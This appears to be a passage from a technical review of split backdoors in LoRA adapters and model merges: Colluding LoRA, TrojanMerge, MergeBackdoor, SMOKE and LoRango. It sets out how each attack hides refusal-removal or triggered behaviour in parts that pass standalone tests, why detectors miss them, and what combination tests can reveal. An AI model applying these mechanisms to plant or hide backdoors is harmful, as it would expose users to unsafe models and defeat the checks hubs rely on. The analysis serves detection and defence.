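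The mathematics adapter had opposite effects depending on its partner. Adding it to the coding adapter lowered the attack success rate from 16.0 to 4.3 per cent, but adding it to the style adapter raised the rate from below 2 per cent to 60.5 per cent. A fixed push of 0.6 cannot explain this, because it would move the model away from refusal in both cases. The push must depend on what else is in the model, or other directions must matter. Testers therefore cannot estimate an adapter's effect in a new combination by measuring it in another.

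Ding's control is also narrow because it uses only one coding adapter. In the invented example, a benign adapter that happened to push 0.5 would bring the total with either colluding adapter to 1.1 and switch off refusals by accident. This did not happen with Ding's coding adapter, but the control doesn't show how often it would happen with the thousands of adapters on a hub. Measuring that would require combining each colluding adapter with many unrelated ones.

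Ma and colleagues provide a wider baseline for benign changes. They merged each of three base models separately with a benign mathematics adapter and with an "uncensored" fine-tune, with its refusals removed. Using four merge methods and five coefficients, they produced 120 merged models and tested each on 400 HarmBench requests. They counted an answer as harmful only if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 classified it as harmful.

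The effect of the mathematics adapter depended on the base model. Merging it lowered the attack success rate from 20 per cent to as low as 9 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17 per cent to as low as 7 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. Mistral-7B refused less to begin with, and its rate was 48 per cent before merging. Both the mathematics adapter and the uncensored fine-tune raised that rate, to between 51 and 65 per cent. The four merge methods gave results within 3.5 points of one another.

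The drops on Qwen and Llama are relevant to Ding's adapters, which also scored below their base model when loaded alone. Unusually low rates are not enough to identify colluding adapters, because an ordinary mathematics adapter can produce them too. Ma and colleagues traced their own drops mostly to how requests for copyrighted text were scored, so the merged models had not really become safer.

These merges each add a single skill to a base model, so they do not show what two benign adapters do together. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested that case by merging five ordinary task models in all ten possible pairs and giving the results AdvBench requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals). The average attack success rate stayed near zero. Benign merging can therefore leave refusals intact, at least when the base model is well aligned, so a rise of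 more than 50 points like Ding's needs an explanation, though a rise of 10 points does not by itself suggest an attack.

### Two, three or four colluding adapters

Splitting the attack did not make it weaker. For comparison, Ding trained a single adapter to switch off refusals openly, and it reached 52.5 per cent, less than the pair's 60.5 per cent. That adapter would fail any standalone refusal test, whereas the two adapters in the pair averaged 1.3 per cent when each was loaded alone.

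With three adapters, the combined rate rose to 65.4 per cent and the average for single adapters fell to 0.6 per cent. With four, the rates were almost the same, at 65.1 and 0.5 per cent respectively. Ding concludes that two or three adapters suit an attacker best, because each additional adapter makes a user less likely to assemble the whole set.

The chance that a user combines all of the attacker's adapters could fall quickly as the number of adapters grows. If a user chose each adapter independently with a probability of 1 in 100, the chance of choosing both of two would be 1 in 10,000, and the chance of choosing all of three would be 1 in a million. But users do not choose independently, and an attacker could raise these odds by recommending the adapters for use together or by advertising skills that people often want at the same time, such as a language and a school subject.

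For the larger sets, Ding reports rates for single adapters and for the complete set, but not for part of a set. It is therefore unclear whether two of his three adapters would already switch off some refusals. If they would, testing pairs would also reveal larger sets. If they behave like the three adapters that push 0.4 each, testing pairs would miss them, and a hub cannot test every possible set instead, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of adapters.

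### Whether Colluding LoRA works at other coefficients

Ding measured attack success only with every adapter at full strength. For other coefficients, he plotted two losses on harmful requests, varying the coefficients of the two adapters separately from (0, 0), the base model, to (1, 1), the full combination. A loss measures how improbable a given text is for the model. The compliance loss is low when the model is likely to produce the prohibited answer, and the refusal loss is low when it is likely to produce a refusal such as "Sorry, I cannot".

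With either adapter alone, the refusal loss was about as low as in the base model, and it became high only near the full combination. The compliance loss fell partway with one adapter, then dropped steeply as the other approached full strength. Because both changes covered a continuous area around (1, 1), Ding suggests that the attack would survive weighted merges and small changes in the coefficients.

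This is plausible for small changes, but averaging moves the pair to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the base model and the full combination. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts prescribed texts, and the answers it generates may differ. Ding later revised and retitled the paper, but the revised version still contains no attack success rates for averaged adapters. The plot also doesn't cover merge options that add the factors instead of the products, which creates cross terms that might strengthen the attack or stop it from working.

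Even if averaging restores refusals, the model may still be closer to the threshold than it was without the adapters. At a push of 0.6, a jailbreak prompt that adds another 0.5 would succeed, although it would fail on the base model. Nobody has reported testing jailbreaks on an averaged colluding pair. Ma and colleagues found, however, that a model's refusal of plain harmful requests poorly predicts its resistance to jailbreaks. They tried six public jailbreak templates on merged models that included their mathematics adapter and had looked safe. The templates succeeded for 66 to 76 per cent of requests on Qwen2.5-7B and for 22 to 24 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B.

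Merging did not necessarily cause this weakness. Another attack, which automatically searches for text to append to the request, raised the unmerged Qwen model's rate from 24 to 48 per cent and that of one mathematics merge from 10 to 28 per cent. A tester who uses jailbreaks on a combination should therefore run the same ones on the base model before attributing the weakness to the adapters.

The gradual fall in compliance loss may help defenders. In the invented example, an adapter that pushes 0.6 already has a measurable effect, although the model still refuses. A tester might notice this in a standalone test by recording how probable a harmful answer had become, as well as whether the model gave one. Ding did not investigate whether this measurement separates colluding adapters from benign ones. His coding adapter weakened refusals without any malicious purpose, which suggests that false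 alarms would be common.

### TrojanMerge: parts that work when averaged

TrojanMerge hides its parts in whole fine-tuned models. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with a weight change, ΔW, that removes refusals. They split it between two models so that an equal average of the models contains ΔW at full strength. They put the parts in one set of matrices in the feed-forward layers.

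Two constraints are meant to keep each model inconspicuous before merging. Under the safety constraint, the hidden part may make a layer's response to harmful requests stronger or weaker but should not change its direction, so that the model still recognises and refuses them. The ability constraint treats each altered matrix as one long list of numbers and requires the hidden part to be at right angles to what remains after the alteration, which Li and colleagues expect to limit the damage to ordinary skills. The hidden parts were no longer concealed without the safety constraint, and the models lost most of their competence without the ability constraint.

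A third rule makes the attack work after merging. If ΔU₁ and ΔU₂ are the parts that the attacker subtracts from the two models, they must satisfy

ΔU₁ + ΔU₂ = 2ΔW

so that their average is exactly ΔW. Any two parts that obey this rule have the form

ΔU₁ = ΔW + M and ΔU₂ = ΔW − M

where M is half the difference between them. Each model therefore contains the whole harmful change together with a mask, M or −M, and the masks cancel when a user averages the models.

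Averaging was always safe in the example with a single push because that example had no mask. With masks, two safe models can have a harmful average. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that refusal fails only when the harmful push minus the size of the mask exceeds 1.0. Two models each have a push of 1.2, one with a mask of +0.5 and the other with a mask of −0.5. Alone, each reaches 0.7 and refuses. In their average, the push is still 1.2 but the masks cancel to 0, so refusal fails.

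Masks of this kind could also explain why, in Ding's control, the mathematics adapter lowered the success rate when combined with the coding adapter. The mathematics adapter may contain something that strengthens refusals until the style adapter cancels it. Ding does not test this explanation.

### What TrojanMerge achieved

Li and colleagues tested one pair of models from each of three families, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each pair consisted of a chat model and another instruction-tuned model. They describe the experiments as covering nine models, but three of these are the base models from which the pairs descend. They built the hidden parts with harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection, and measured success on the 520 requests in AdvBench. The merges in this table use task arithmetic:

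| Attack success rate on AdvBench | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chat model | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| Clean instruction-tuned model | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Merge of the two clean models | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Altered chat model alone | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Altered instruction-tuned model alone | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the two altered models | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

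Merging the altered models activates the attack. For each family, the merged model answered at least 42 percentage points more of the harmful requests than either altered model alone. Merges of clean models answered at most 24 per cent of the requests, so merging alone did not cause the increase.

The claim that the altered models are safe on their own is much weaker. The altered Llama 2 chat model answered about 137 of the 520 requests, while the clean one answered about 16. For Llama 3, the share of requests answered rose from 1.0 to 23.3 per cent in one altered model and stayed at 3.1 per cent in the other. A hub that ran AdvBench on each upload and compared the result with the clean model's would have detected both Llama 2 uploads and one of the two Llama 3 uploads. Only the Mistral pair would have passed, and the clean Mistral models already answered more than a fifth of the requests.

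The altered models would also have looked suspicious on MMLU, a test of general ability, where each lost between 5.3 and 16 points. The Mistral chat model lost the most, falling from 64.1 to 48.1 per cent. Li and colleagues call the losses minimal, but anyone who knew the original model's score would notice them. Ding's attack, Colluding LoRA, is much harder to notice before the adapters are combined. In Ding's experiments, no single colluding adapter lowered the MMLU score by more than 0.6 points.

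The reported success rates are close to a worst case for the user because, where Li and colleagues do not state the merge settings, they report the highest rate from the several combinations they tried. They also do not explain how they judged answers harmful, so their figures are hard to compare with Ding's.

### How merge settings change the result

TrojanMerge worked with four merge methods. Averaged over the three families, the attack success rate was 79.4 per cent with task arithmetic, 79.1 with TIES, 77.1 with DARE and 73.6 with KnOTS, which brings the updates into a shared coordinate system before merging them. The lowest single result was 60.6 per cent, for Llama 2 with KnOTS.

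The balance between the models mattered more than the choice of method. If a user gives one model the weight x and the other 1 − x, the merged model contains

ΔW + (2x − 1)M

The mask disappears at equal weights, but a fifth of it remains at x = 0.6 and four fifths at x = 0.9. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 84.8 per cent at 0.6 to 46.9 per cent at 0.9, which is the direction the formula suggests. Testers looking for this kind of attack should include an equal-weight merge, because a merge dominated by one model leaves most of the mask in place.

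The strength of the merge also had a large effect. Li and colleagues multiplied the combined update by a scale between 0 and 1. The attack had little effect at 0.4 or below, with a rate of 20.0 per cent on Llama 3, but refusals fell sharply near 0.6. All three model families were most vulnerable at a scale of 1. The sharp drop resembles the threshold in the invented example.

DARE's random deletions can remove a piece of M from one model and leave the opposite piece in the other. This may be why heavy deletion sometimes weakened the attack. On Llama 3, the rate was only 14.2 per cent when DARE deleted 80 per cent of the values. On Mistral, it stayed above 63.1 per cent at every setting, so a user cannot rely on DARE as a defence.

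The masks do not explain the results with TIES. Because TIES keeps only one sign at each position, M and −M should not cancel. Yet the attack on Llama 3 succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time when TIES kept the largest half of the values, and 56.0 per cent when it kept only a tenth. The harmful change evidently does not require every weight to cancel exactly.

Li and colleagues also tried a defence by Hammoud and colleagues that uses safety data to choose the merge weights. It gave one altered model almost all the weight and the other almost none. They count this as a failure of the defence because the user gets no real merge. But such a merge should behave much like one altered model alone, which answered between 3.1 and 29.0 per cent of the requests, far fewer than the balanced merge. They report no attack success rate for the defended merge, so the experiment does not show that the attack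 defeated the defence. A user could even treat such lopsided weights as a warning that the two models do not combine safely.

TrojanMerge might not work with LoRA adapters. Li and colleagues altered whole matrices, and a small adapter might not have enough rank to hold both the harmful change and a convincing mask. If the attack did work, the two adapters could be dangerous at coefficients of 0.5 each, where Colluding LoRA may be inactive. A tester may detect a pair like Ding's only by adding the adapters at full strength. A hub that does not know how its users will combine a pair should therefore test both the average and the full sum.

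## Adapters that together respond to a trigger or recognise a partner

Testers can check a combination of adapters for Colluding LoRA with plain harmful requests, but these would not expose MergeBackdoor or LoRango. MergeBackdoor needs the attacker's trigger in the input as well as the right combination. LoRango attacks image generators and works with ordinary prompts, but it activates only when a user loads two adapters that the attacker made for each other.

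### MergeBackdoor's two training aims

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) showed that several models that do not respond to a trigger can be merged into one that does. The conference slides contrast this attack, MergeBackdoor, with earlier ones in which a single malicious model compromises the merged model.

The attacker trains the parts together with two opposed aims. Each part, used alone, must give the correct answer on every input, even one that contains the trigger. The merged model must answer clean inputs correctly but give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present. The attacker adjusts only the parts, in small steps. After each step, the attacker recomputes the merged model from them and measures how far the parts and the merged model are from meeting these aims, then uses the result to make the next adjustment.

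A standalone test with the right trigger, which exposes a BadMerging upload, therefore finds nothing unusual in either part.

### Why the two aims do not conflict

A merged model can do something that none of its parts does, because a neural network need not behave the same way at the average of two sets of weights as it does at either set. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoor may reside in "benign" parameters, meaning weights that cause no harm in the model that contains them. The parts can then be harmless while their average has the backdoor, since these two aims apply to different sets of weights.

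One invented weight, w, is enough to show this. Suppose that on inputs with the trigger, the model's score for the attacker's label is

1 − |w|

where |w| is the size of w without its sign. On clean inputs w has no effect. One part has w = 1 and the other has w = −1, so both score 0 and ignore the trigger. Their average has w = 0 and scores 1. If a user gives one part 90 per cent of the merge, w is 0.8 and the score is only 0.2.

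TrojanMerge's masks cancel in the same way. Li and colleagues prescribed how the two hidden parts must add up, whereas Wang and colleagues find suitable weights through training. An investigator therefore cannot look for one particular arithmetic relation between two uploads.

### What Wang and colleagues tested

The experiments covered image classifiers (vision transformers, or ViT), text classifiers based on the older language model BERT, and two large language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. They used six image datasets and six text datasets. Each pair of ViT or BERT adapters combined two tasks, such as photographs of everyday objects with handwritten digits, or film reviews with news topics.

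The attack success rates were all at the level of random guessing before merging and close to 100 per cent afterwards. If a test set has ten equally common classes, a tenth of its images already belong to the attacker's target class, so a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger has an attack success rate of 10 per cent unless the tester removes those images. With two classes, the rate is 50 per cent. It is therefore more useful to compare attack success rates with a clean model's rate on the same images than with zero.

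Wang and colleagues merged the parts by simple averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. On the ViT and BERT pairs, they also varied the balance between the parts, the overall scale of the merge and the share of values that TIES and DARE reset. The attack success rate stayed high wherever the merged model kept its normal performance. A user therefore cannot expect to find a setting that keeps both skills and removes the backdoor. A tester who has the trigger can reasonably start with any setting at which both advertised skills still work.

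It is less clear whether MergeBackdoor works with LoRA adapters. The ViT and BERT parts were whole fine-tuned models. For the language models, the guide to Wang and colleagues' released code describes using a script to merge two fine-tuned adapters, so the attack can evidently be built into adapters of some kind, but the guide does not specify which type. The researchers have also published trained models, so a hub can check whether its own combination tests find a known split backdoor. The detectors they used largely failed to flag the parts before merging.

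### One dormant upload that works with benign partners

MergeBackdoor works only if all the attacker's malicious uploads (at least two) end up in the same merge. The attack still worked when Wang and colleagues added clean models to the merge, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) overstate the requirement in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* when they object that it assumes control of every model. Their own attack, SMOKE, removes the need to get all the malicious parts into the same merge.

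SMOKE uses one malicious upload, which on its own refuses harmful requests with or without the trigger, a meaningless three-word phrase. Once a user merges it with benign models fine-tuned from the same base, the merged model answers harmful requests that contain the trigger. The attacker doesn't know in advance which benign models the user will choose, so they train the upload against simulated ones that tend to suppress the backdoor.

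Chen and colleagues tested this on 120 harmful requests that they had kept out of training. These are the results when they merged the upload with one published model by task arithmetic:

| Attack success rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload alone, with trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Merge, without trigger | 10.8% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Merge, with trigger | 92.5% | 86.7% | 95.8% |
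| Merge without the attack, with trigger | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

TIES and DARE gave similar rates, and so did merges with a second benign model. Chen and colleagues scored answers crudely, counting any answer as harmful if it contained none of 40 phrases typical of refusals. An irrelevant answer could therefore count as a success, and a harmful answer containing "is not" as a refusal. Such errors could hardly produce a difference of 80 points or more. A greater limitation is that each base model had only two partners.

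Their explanation uses a safety boundary, which separates the weights at which the model refuses from those at which it does not. Suppose a model stops refusing when some internal signal passes 1.0. With the trigger in the prompt, the upload's signal is 0.95, so it refuses. Merging changes the weights slightly and raises the signal by 0.1 to 1.05, so the merged model does not refuse. Without the trigger, the signal starts at 0.3 and merging raises it only to 0.4, so the model still refuses.

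Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a set of weights that a particular merge moves from inside the boundary to outside it. Any such weights must be no further from the boundary than the merge moves them. The claim that one upload can work with many partners rests on the experiments and a second, preliminary analysis, not on this theorem. The theorem does suggest a weakness in the attack, because additional safety training can push the upload away from the boundary. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such training neutralises the backdoor to some extent.

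SMOKE is not a split backdoor in the sense used here, because the partner contributes nothing malicious. A hub may also need less testing to find SMOKE's backdoor. A tester has to merge both parts of a MergeBackdoor pair to find it, but merging an upload like SMOKE's with one ordinary benign model may be enough if the tester has the trigger.

BEAT, a detector that looks for trigger phrases in incoming prompts, works much better after merging. Chen and colleagues measured how well it separated 100 prompts with the trigger from 100 without, on a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect. It scored between 50 and 57 per cent on the three uploads before merging and between 94 and 100 per cent on the merged models. The low scores are unsurprising because an unmerged upload refuses both kinds of prompt, which leaves the detector little to find. BEAT can protect a merged model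 in use, but it examines prompts one by one, so it can flag a trigger only when somebody sends it.

### How LoRango's branches cancel

LoRango attacks diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One adapter, the Signature, writes a faint code into the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. The other, the Payload, contains a reader for that code and two opposing branches. The branches cancel each other out unless the code is present, in which case they apply the attacker's change to the image.

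The branches use a calculation that the generator already contains. In certain layers, the model multiplies one set of numbers, the values, by another set, the gates, after passing the gates through a curve called GELU. This curve leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero. If b is the gate's usual level and δ is the shift caused by the code, the Payload's response is approximately

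u × (GELU(b + δ) − GELU(b))

where u determines what the response does to the picture. The signal branch contributes GELU(b + δ), and the reference branch subtracts GELU(b).

Take b = 1 and u = 1, and let the code occupy two activations. The matching Signature adds (0.5, 0) to them. The Payload's reader multiplies the two numbers by 4 and 0 and adds the results, so δ = 2. A Signature from another pair adds (0.01, 0.5), which the reader turns into δ = 0.04. The numbers are invented, but the GELU values are real:

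| Loaded | δ | Signal branch | Reference branch | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload alone | 0 | 0.841 | −0.841 | 0 |
| Payload with another pair's Signature | 0.04 | 0.885 | −0.841 | 0.044 |
| Payload with its own Signature | 2 | 2.996 | −0.841 | 2.155 |

The Signature alone has no branches to release, so its response is also 0. Real activations contain many more numbers, which leaves room for many codes that barely overlap. Ordinary pictures also change the activations, and the reader must not respond to those changes as if they were a code. LoRango relies on the normalisation step before the gate to help keep b steady, because that step gives each list of activations a fixed average and spread.

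Both adapters are ordinary LoRA files that standard software loads at fixed scales, without any change to the base model. The recognition happens in the model's own non-linear layers and doesn't involve either adapter checking the other's file or name.

An experiment on eight layers supports this account of the cancellation. With the full cancellation, the attack success rate was 99 per cent, and the mean squared error between images from a single adapter and those from its benign original was 0.005. When the researchers removed the part that acts on the output, the success rate was still 97 per cent, but the error rose to 0.071. That part evidently serves mainly to hide the attack when an adapter is used alone.

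### Results for matched pairs

The researchers tested LoRango on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, SDXL and v1.5. They generated 3,000 pictures for each condition, and Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each picture showed the attacker's change:

| Loaded | SDXL | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Either benign original | 0% | 0% |
| Signature alone | 2.8% | 3.8% |
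| Payload alone | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Signature and Payload | 98.7% | 97.9% |

The standalone rates are low but not zero. At 2.8 per cent, a tester who generated 20 pictures would have about a 43 per cent chance of getting at least one with the attacker's change, and about a 94 per cent chance with 100 pictures. Recognising such a picture is harder than producing it, because the tester does not know what change to look for and has no benign original to compare it with.

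On samples of 100, the attack's success rate was 100 per cent for replacing a picture's main object, 98 per cent for changing its style, 99 per cent for changing materials and 99 per cent for disrupting the scene's structure. The researchers also used each of these four types of change to try to produce six kinds of disturbing content, including nudity, violence and self-harm. The success rate was at least 80 per cent in 17 of the 24 cases. A user who enters an ordinary prompt could therefore get a picture that a platform's rules prohibit.

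A second measurement, which uses CLIP to calculate how far a picture has moved towards a description of the target, agrees only loosely with the judge. In one experiment with the code in a single layer, the judge counted 46 per cent of pictures as successes, but the average movement was only 0.001. With eight layers, the figures were 99 per cent and 0.085. The average can hide large changes in individual pictures, but the judge may also have been too lenient in borderline cases. Such leniency is unlikely to explain the main result, because the standalone rates were low.

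The evidence is much thinner for SD3 and FLUX, which have a different internal design. The researchers generated only 20 pictures per condition, and the attack succeeded on 19 with SD3 and 16 with FLUX. This shows that the attack can work on both generators, but with so few pictures, the results are compatible with true success rates of roughly 76 to 99 per cent for SD3 and 58 to 92 per cent for FLUX.

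### Only the right partner activates the attack

To measure how selective the pairs are, the researchers made four Signatures and four Payloads and tried all 16 pairings. The target appeared in six of 1,200 cases (0.50 per cent) across the 12 mismatched pairings, and five of those six involved the same Payload. With eight pairs, there was no activation in 5,600 mismatched cases, though the single adapters differed more from their benign originals.

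A hub therefore cannot test LoRango's adapters with one standard partner, as it might test an upload like SMOKE's. A Payload that behaves normally with a hundred adapters may still have a matching Signature among those the hub hasn't tried. In this respect LoRango is harder to find than MergeBackdoor, but once the matching pair is loaded, almost any prompt will reveal the backdoor.

Loading additional adapters did not reliably hide the attack. With four unrelated adapters loaded beside the matched pair, the success rate was 87 per cent for the style change and at least 95 per cent for the other three. One unrelated adapter strengthened the structural change, moving it about a third further towards the target. A test that loaded all six adapters at once would have revealed the attack, but the tester would still have had to find out which two adapters were responsible.

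The attack also succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time on RealVisXL, a generator compatible with SDXL, without retraining. Changes to picture size, adapter scale, the number of denoising steps and how strongly the generator follows the prompt left success between 81 and 99 per cent. These experiments load the adapters side by side and do not cover averages, TIES or merges that add the factors. Averaging could matter a great deal because, in the numerical example, it would halve both the code that the Signature writes and the reader in the Payload, reducing δ from 2 to 0.5.

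### The four-run difference

A bad result from a combination does not by itself show that the adapters interact. One of them may be responsible alone, or each may contribute a little. *LoRango* isolates what is specific to the combination by comparing four runs of the model, with both adapters, with each one alone and with neither:

D = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither)

Here f can be any measurement of the model, such as an attack success rate, a number calculated from a picture or the activations in one layer. All four runs must use the same prompts and, for an image generator, the same initial noise.

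Suppose the measurement is n without adapters, one adapter always adds a, and the other always adds c. The difference is then

(n + a + c) − (n + a) − (n + c) + n = 0

Every term cancels, however large a and c are. If D is not 0, the effect of one adapter depends on whether the other is present. In LoRango's numerical example, the four measurements are 2.155, 0, 0 and 0, so D is 2.155. For the SDXL results, D is 98.7 − 2.8 − 3.4 + 0, or 92.5 percentage points.

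Ding's HarmBench results show how D helps when the adapters also have effects of their own. For the colluding pair on Llama3-8B, D is 60.5 − 0.9 − 1.6 + 5.6 = 63.6 points. For the benign coding adapter combined with the style adapter, D is about 5 points, because the coding adapter alone produced nearly all of the combination's increase over the base model. For the coding and mathematics adapters, D is about −7 points, so together they were safer than their separate effects would predict.

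Each adapter must also run alone at the same coefficient it has in the combination. Suppose two adapters have purely additive effects and each raises a signal by 0.6 at full strength. Their average also raises it by 0.6. Subtracting the two full-strength runs would give 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.6, a false sign of interaction. Subtracting half-strength runs gives 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0 = 0, the correct result for additive effects.

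Merging the factors instead of the products can produce a difference even in a layer with no non-linear step. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the merged update was [1 1; 1 1] and the separate updates were [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]. The difference is

[1 1; 1 1] − [1 0; 0 0] − [0 0; 0 1] = [0 1; 1 0]

which consists of exactly the two cross terms. To learn whether a harmful interaction comes from the merge method, a tester can repeat the four runs with the adapters stacked, which removes the cross terms.

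### What a large or small difference means

D measures interaction between adapters, which users often want. The Hinglish and mental-health adapters would give a large D on a test of useful advice in Hinglish, because neither adapter could do the task alone. LoRango uses D to define and explain its attack but does not test it as a detector. Using D to detect backdoors would require comparison values from many benign pairs. *From Parameters to Feature Space* offers some reason to expect those values to be small inside the model, since its defence for merged models relies on features being approximately linear across tasks. Exactly linear features would give a D of 0.

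Whether D reveals a split backdoor can depend on what is measured. In the invented example of the style and mathematics adapters, each adapter raises a signal by 0.6, and refusal fails when the signal exceeds 1.0. If D is calculated from the signal, it is 1.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = 0. If D is calculated from whether the model complies, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A tester who calculates D only from activations can therefore miss a working split backdoor, because the adapters' effects on the signal are additive.

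Success rates also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so D can be negative even when the combination is harmful. If each of two adapters alone makes the model answer 60 per cent of harmful requests and both together make it answer all of them, D is 100 − 60 − 60 + 0, or −20 points. A tester should use the combined success rate to decide whether there is harm, and D to decide whether the harm comes from the combination.

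For attacks that need an input trigger, the prompts in all four runs must include it. On Qwen-3.5-9B, the SMOKE upload, its benign partner and the base model all had a success rate of 0, with or without the trigger. The merged model also scored 0 without the trigger, so D was 0. With the trigger, D was 95.8 points.

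## What checking adapters one at a time can show

The four-run comparison needs both adapters, but a hub usually receives them separately and has to judge each one when it arrives. The hub can start by scanning every upload once, which takes little compute. It loads the adapter on its base model, checks that it does its advertised job, tests it with harmful requests and possible trigger phrases, and runs a classifier on the weights. Each adapter needs one scan, so 10,000 adapters need 10,000 scans.

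A pass means the hub found no harm in that file with the prompts and coefficient it used. This can be strong evidence against an ordinary backdoor, but it is weak evidence against a split one, because the attacker designed each file to pass.

### Scans for ordinary backdoors

Lelle built a behavioural scan for adapters like the prompt filter with the "RFC 8472" trigger. The scan puts many short phrases in front of prompts that the filter should block and records how often each phrase gets them through. It looks for a phrase that works much better than the others and for a high average across phrases. On a set of 34 adapters, the scan separated backdoored from clean ones perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it still caught 83 to 87 per cent of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

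The tester does not always need the exact trigger, because a backdoor can also respond to similar phrases. An adapter trained on one RFC reference let through 96 per cent of the blocked prompts when they began with any RFC reference, but only 17 per cent when they cited other standards in the same format. A small Llama model responded to almost any phrase beginning with "per". When the trigger was longer and made of common English words, Lelle found no response to any other category of phrase, and the search for an outlying phrase failed. A hub therefore needs to test many kinds of phrases, and it will still miss some triggers.

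Lelle also tried a scan that doesn't run the model. It measures how much the size of the update, adjusted for matrix dimensions, varies across the adapter's matrices. On a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, this number separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly. On a model with 7 billion parameters, a backdoored adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The adapter's random starting values affected the number more than the strength of the poisoning did. The threshold set for rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A hub can read the rank from the adapter's settings, but it has to calibrate the scan separately for each rank and base model.

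Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report better results with a richer description of the weights in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They calculate five statistics for each of the four kinds of attention matrix and give the resulting 20 numbers to a simple classifier. The classifier labelled every unseen test adapter correctly on three base models from different families. All three models have only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the result does not show whether the method would work on the larger model where Lelle's statistic failed.

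A weight scan can also miss a backdoor by checking the wrong matrices. The 20 numbers describe only the attention layers, but LoRATK can put its backdoor entirely in the feed-forward layers of someone else's useful adapter, leaving nothing from the attacker in the attention matrices. In Colluding LoRA, Ding changed only attention matrices, so a scan that relies on feed-forward matrices, where Lelle found the backdoor signal concentrated, would have nothing to measure.

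Good results on a small benchmark can mislead a hub in other ways. A hub often has no clean samples and no basis for assumptions about the attack. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) tests detectors meant for these conditions on more than 30,000 models, covering common backdoor attacks. Despite their strong published results, the detectors failed on most of the pre-trained models.

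### What detectors found in split backdoors

Ding tested a colluding pair of Llama3-8B adapters with PEFTGuard, a classifier that reads an adapter's weights and labels it benign or backdoored. PEFTGuard consistently labelled both benign. Its training collection, PADBench, contains 13,300 adapters but none that resemble Colluding LoRA, so the experiment shows only that a classifier trained on other attacks did not recognise this one.

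Two adapters are also a very small sample. A classifier that caught three quarters of colluding adapters would miss both of two independent ones about 6 per cent of the time. These two were not independent, because Ding trained them together. He suggests, but did not test, that PEFTGuard missed them because training for a useful skill makes their weights resemble those of ordinary adapters.

Ding also tried SafeLoRA, which compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before safety training and treats the difference as a safety direction. An adapter scores high if its update lies along that direction. A benign adapter had the highest scores and an openly harmful one the lowest. The colluding adapters mostly scored between these two, but the differences were too small to tell the adapters apart. Ding thinks the direction reflects the ability to hold a well-formed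 dialogue as well as safety, which would raise the score of any adapter trained on well-formed conversations.

The intermediate scores could still be a weak sign of the attack, but one benign and one harmful adapter are too few for comparison to tell. Setting a threshold would require knowing how much SafeLoRA's scores vary among benign adapters for different tasks, and many benign adapters might also have intermediate scores.

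Tests of MergeBackdoor gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues ran existing detectors on the parts before merging and on the merged models. They claim in their abstract that "even the most knowledgeable detectors", presumably those given the most information about the attack, found no anomalies in the parts. They are slightly more cautious in their conference slides, concluding that existing methods do not identify the anomalies "effectively", which allows for occasional success.

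It makes sense that detectors that search for a trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, fail when adapters are checked one at a time, because the attacker's trigger does not force any prediction until a user merges the adapters. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the merged model.

The experiments on LoBAM's stealth provide little evidence about split backdoors, because its upload already contains the entire backdoor. The main experiments in *LoRango* compare generated pictures and do not include a weight scanner.

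TrojanMerge is the easiest of the split attacks to notice in a standalone test. Li and colleagues found that the altered models had higher attack success rates, lower exam scores and 6 to 17 per cent higher perplexity on Wikipedia text, meaning they predicted the text less well. Ding's single adapters changed the same kind of measurement by between −5 and +1 per cent. A hub that has the original model's scores could therefore catch some uploads made with TrojanMerge, but Ding's adapters would pass the same checks.

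### Why a standalone test of behaviour cannot be complete

Let f(x; Δ) be the model's answer to prompt x when its weights include the update Δ. Testing one adapter alone measures f(x; Δ₁) for as many prompts as the tester can run. Better prompts would not remove this limit, because the harm is in f(x; Δ₁ + Δ₂) and the tester does not have Δ₂.

Suppose an honest adapter gives exactly the same answers as the colluding one to every prompt. Any rule that judges adapters only by their answers must then pass both or reject both. Testing more prompts does not help, because the answers never differ.

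Attackers have not quite managed to make adapters that show no sign of the attack when tested alone. LoRango's adapters, loaded alone on SDXL, produce the attacker's change in about 3 per cent of pictures, and most of TrojanMerge's uploads comply with more harmful requests than their originals. Ding came closest. According to HarmBench's classifier, only one of his six single adapters on three base models made the model comply with more HarmBench requests than it did without the adapter, a small rise from 3.1 to 4.6 per cent on Gemma2-2B. According to Llama Guard 3, two did, with rises from 31.5 to 34.6 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 25.0 to 25.3 per cent on Gemma2-2B.

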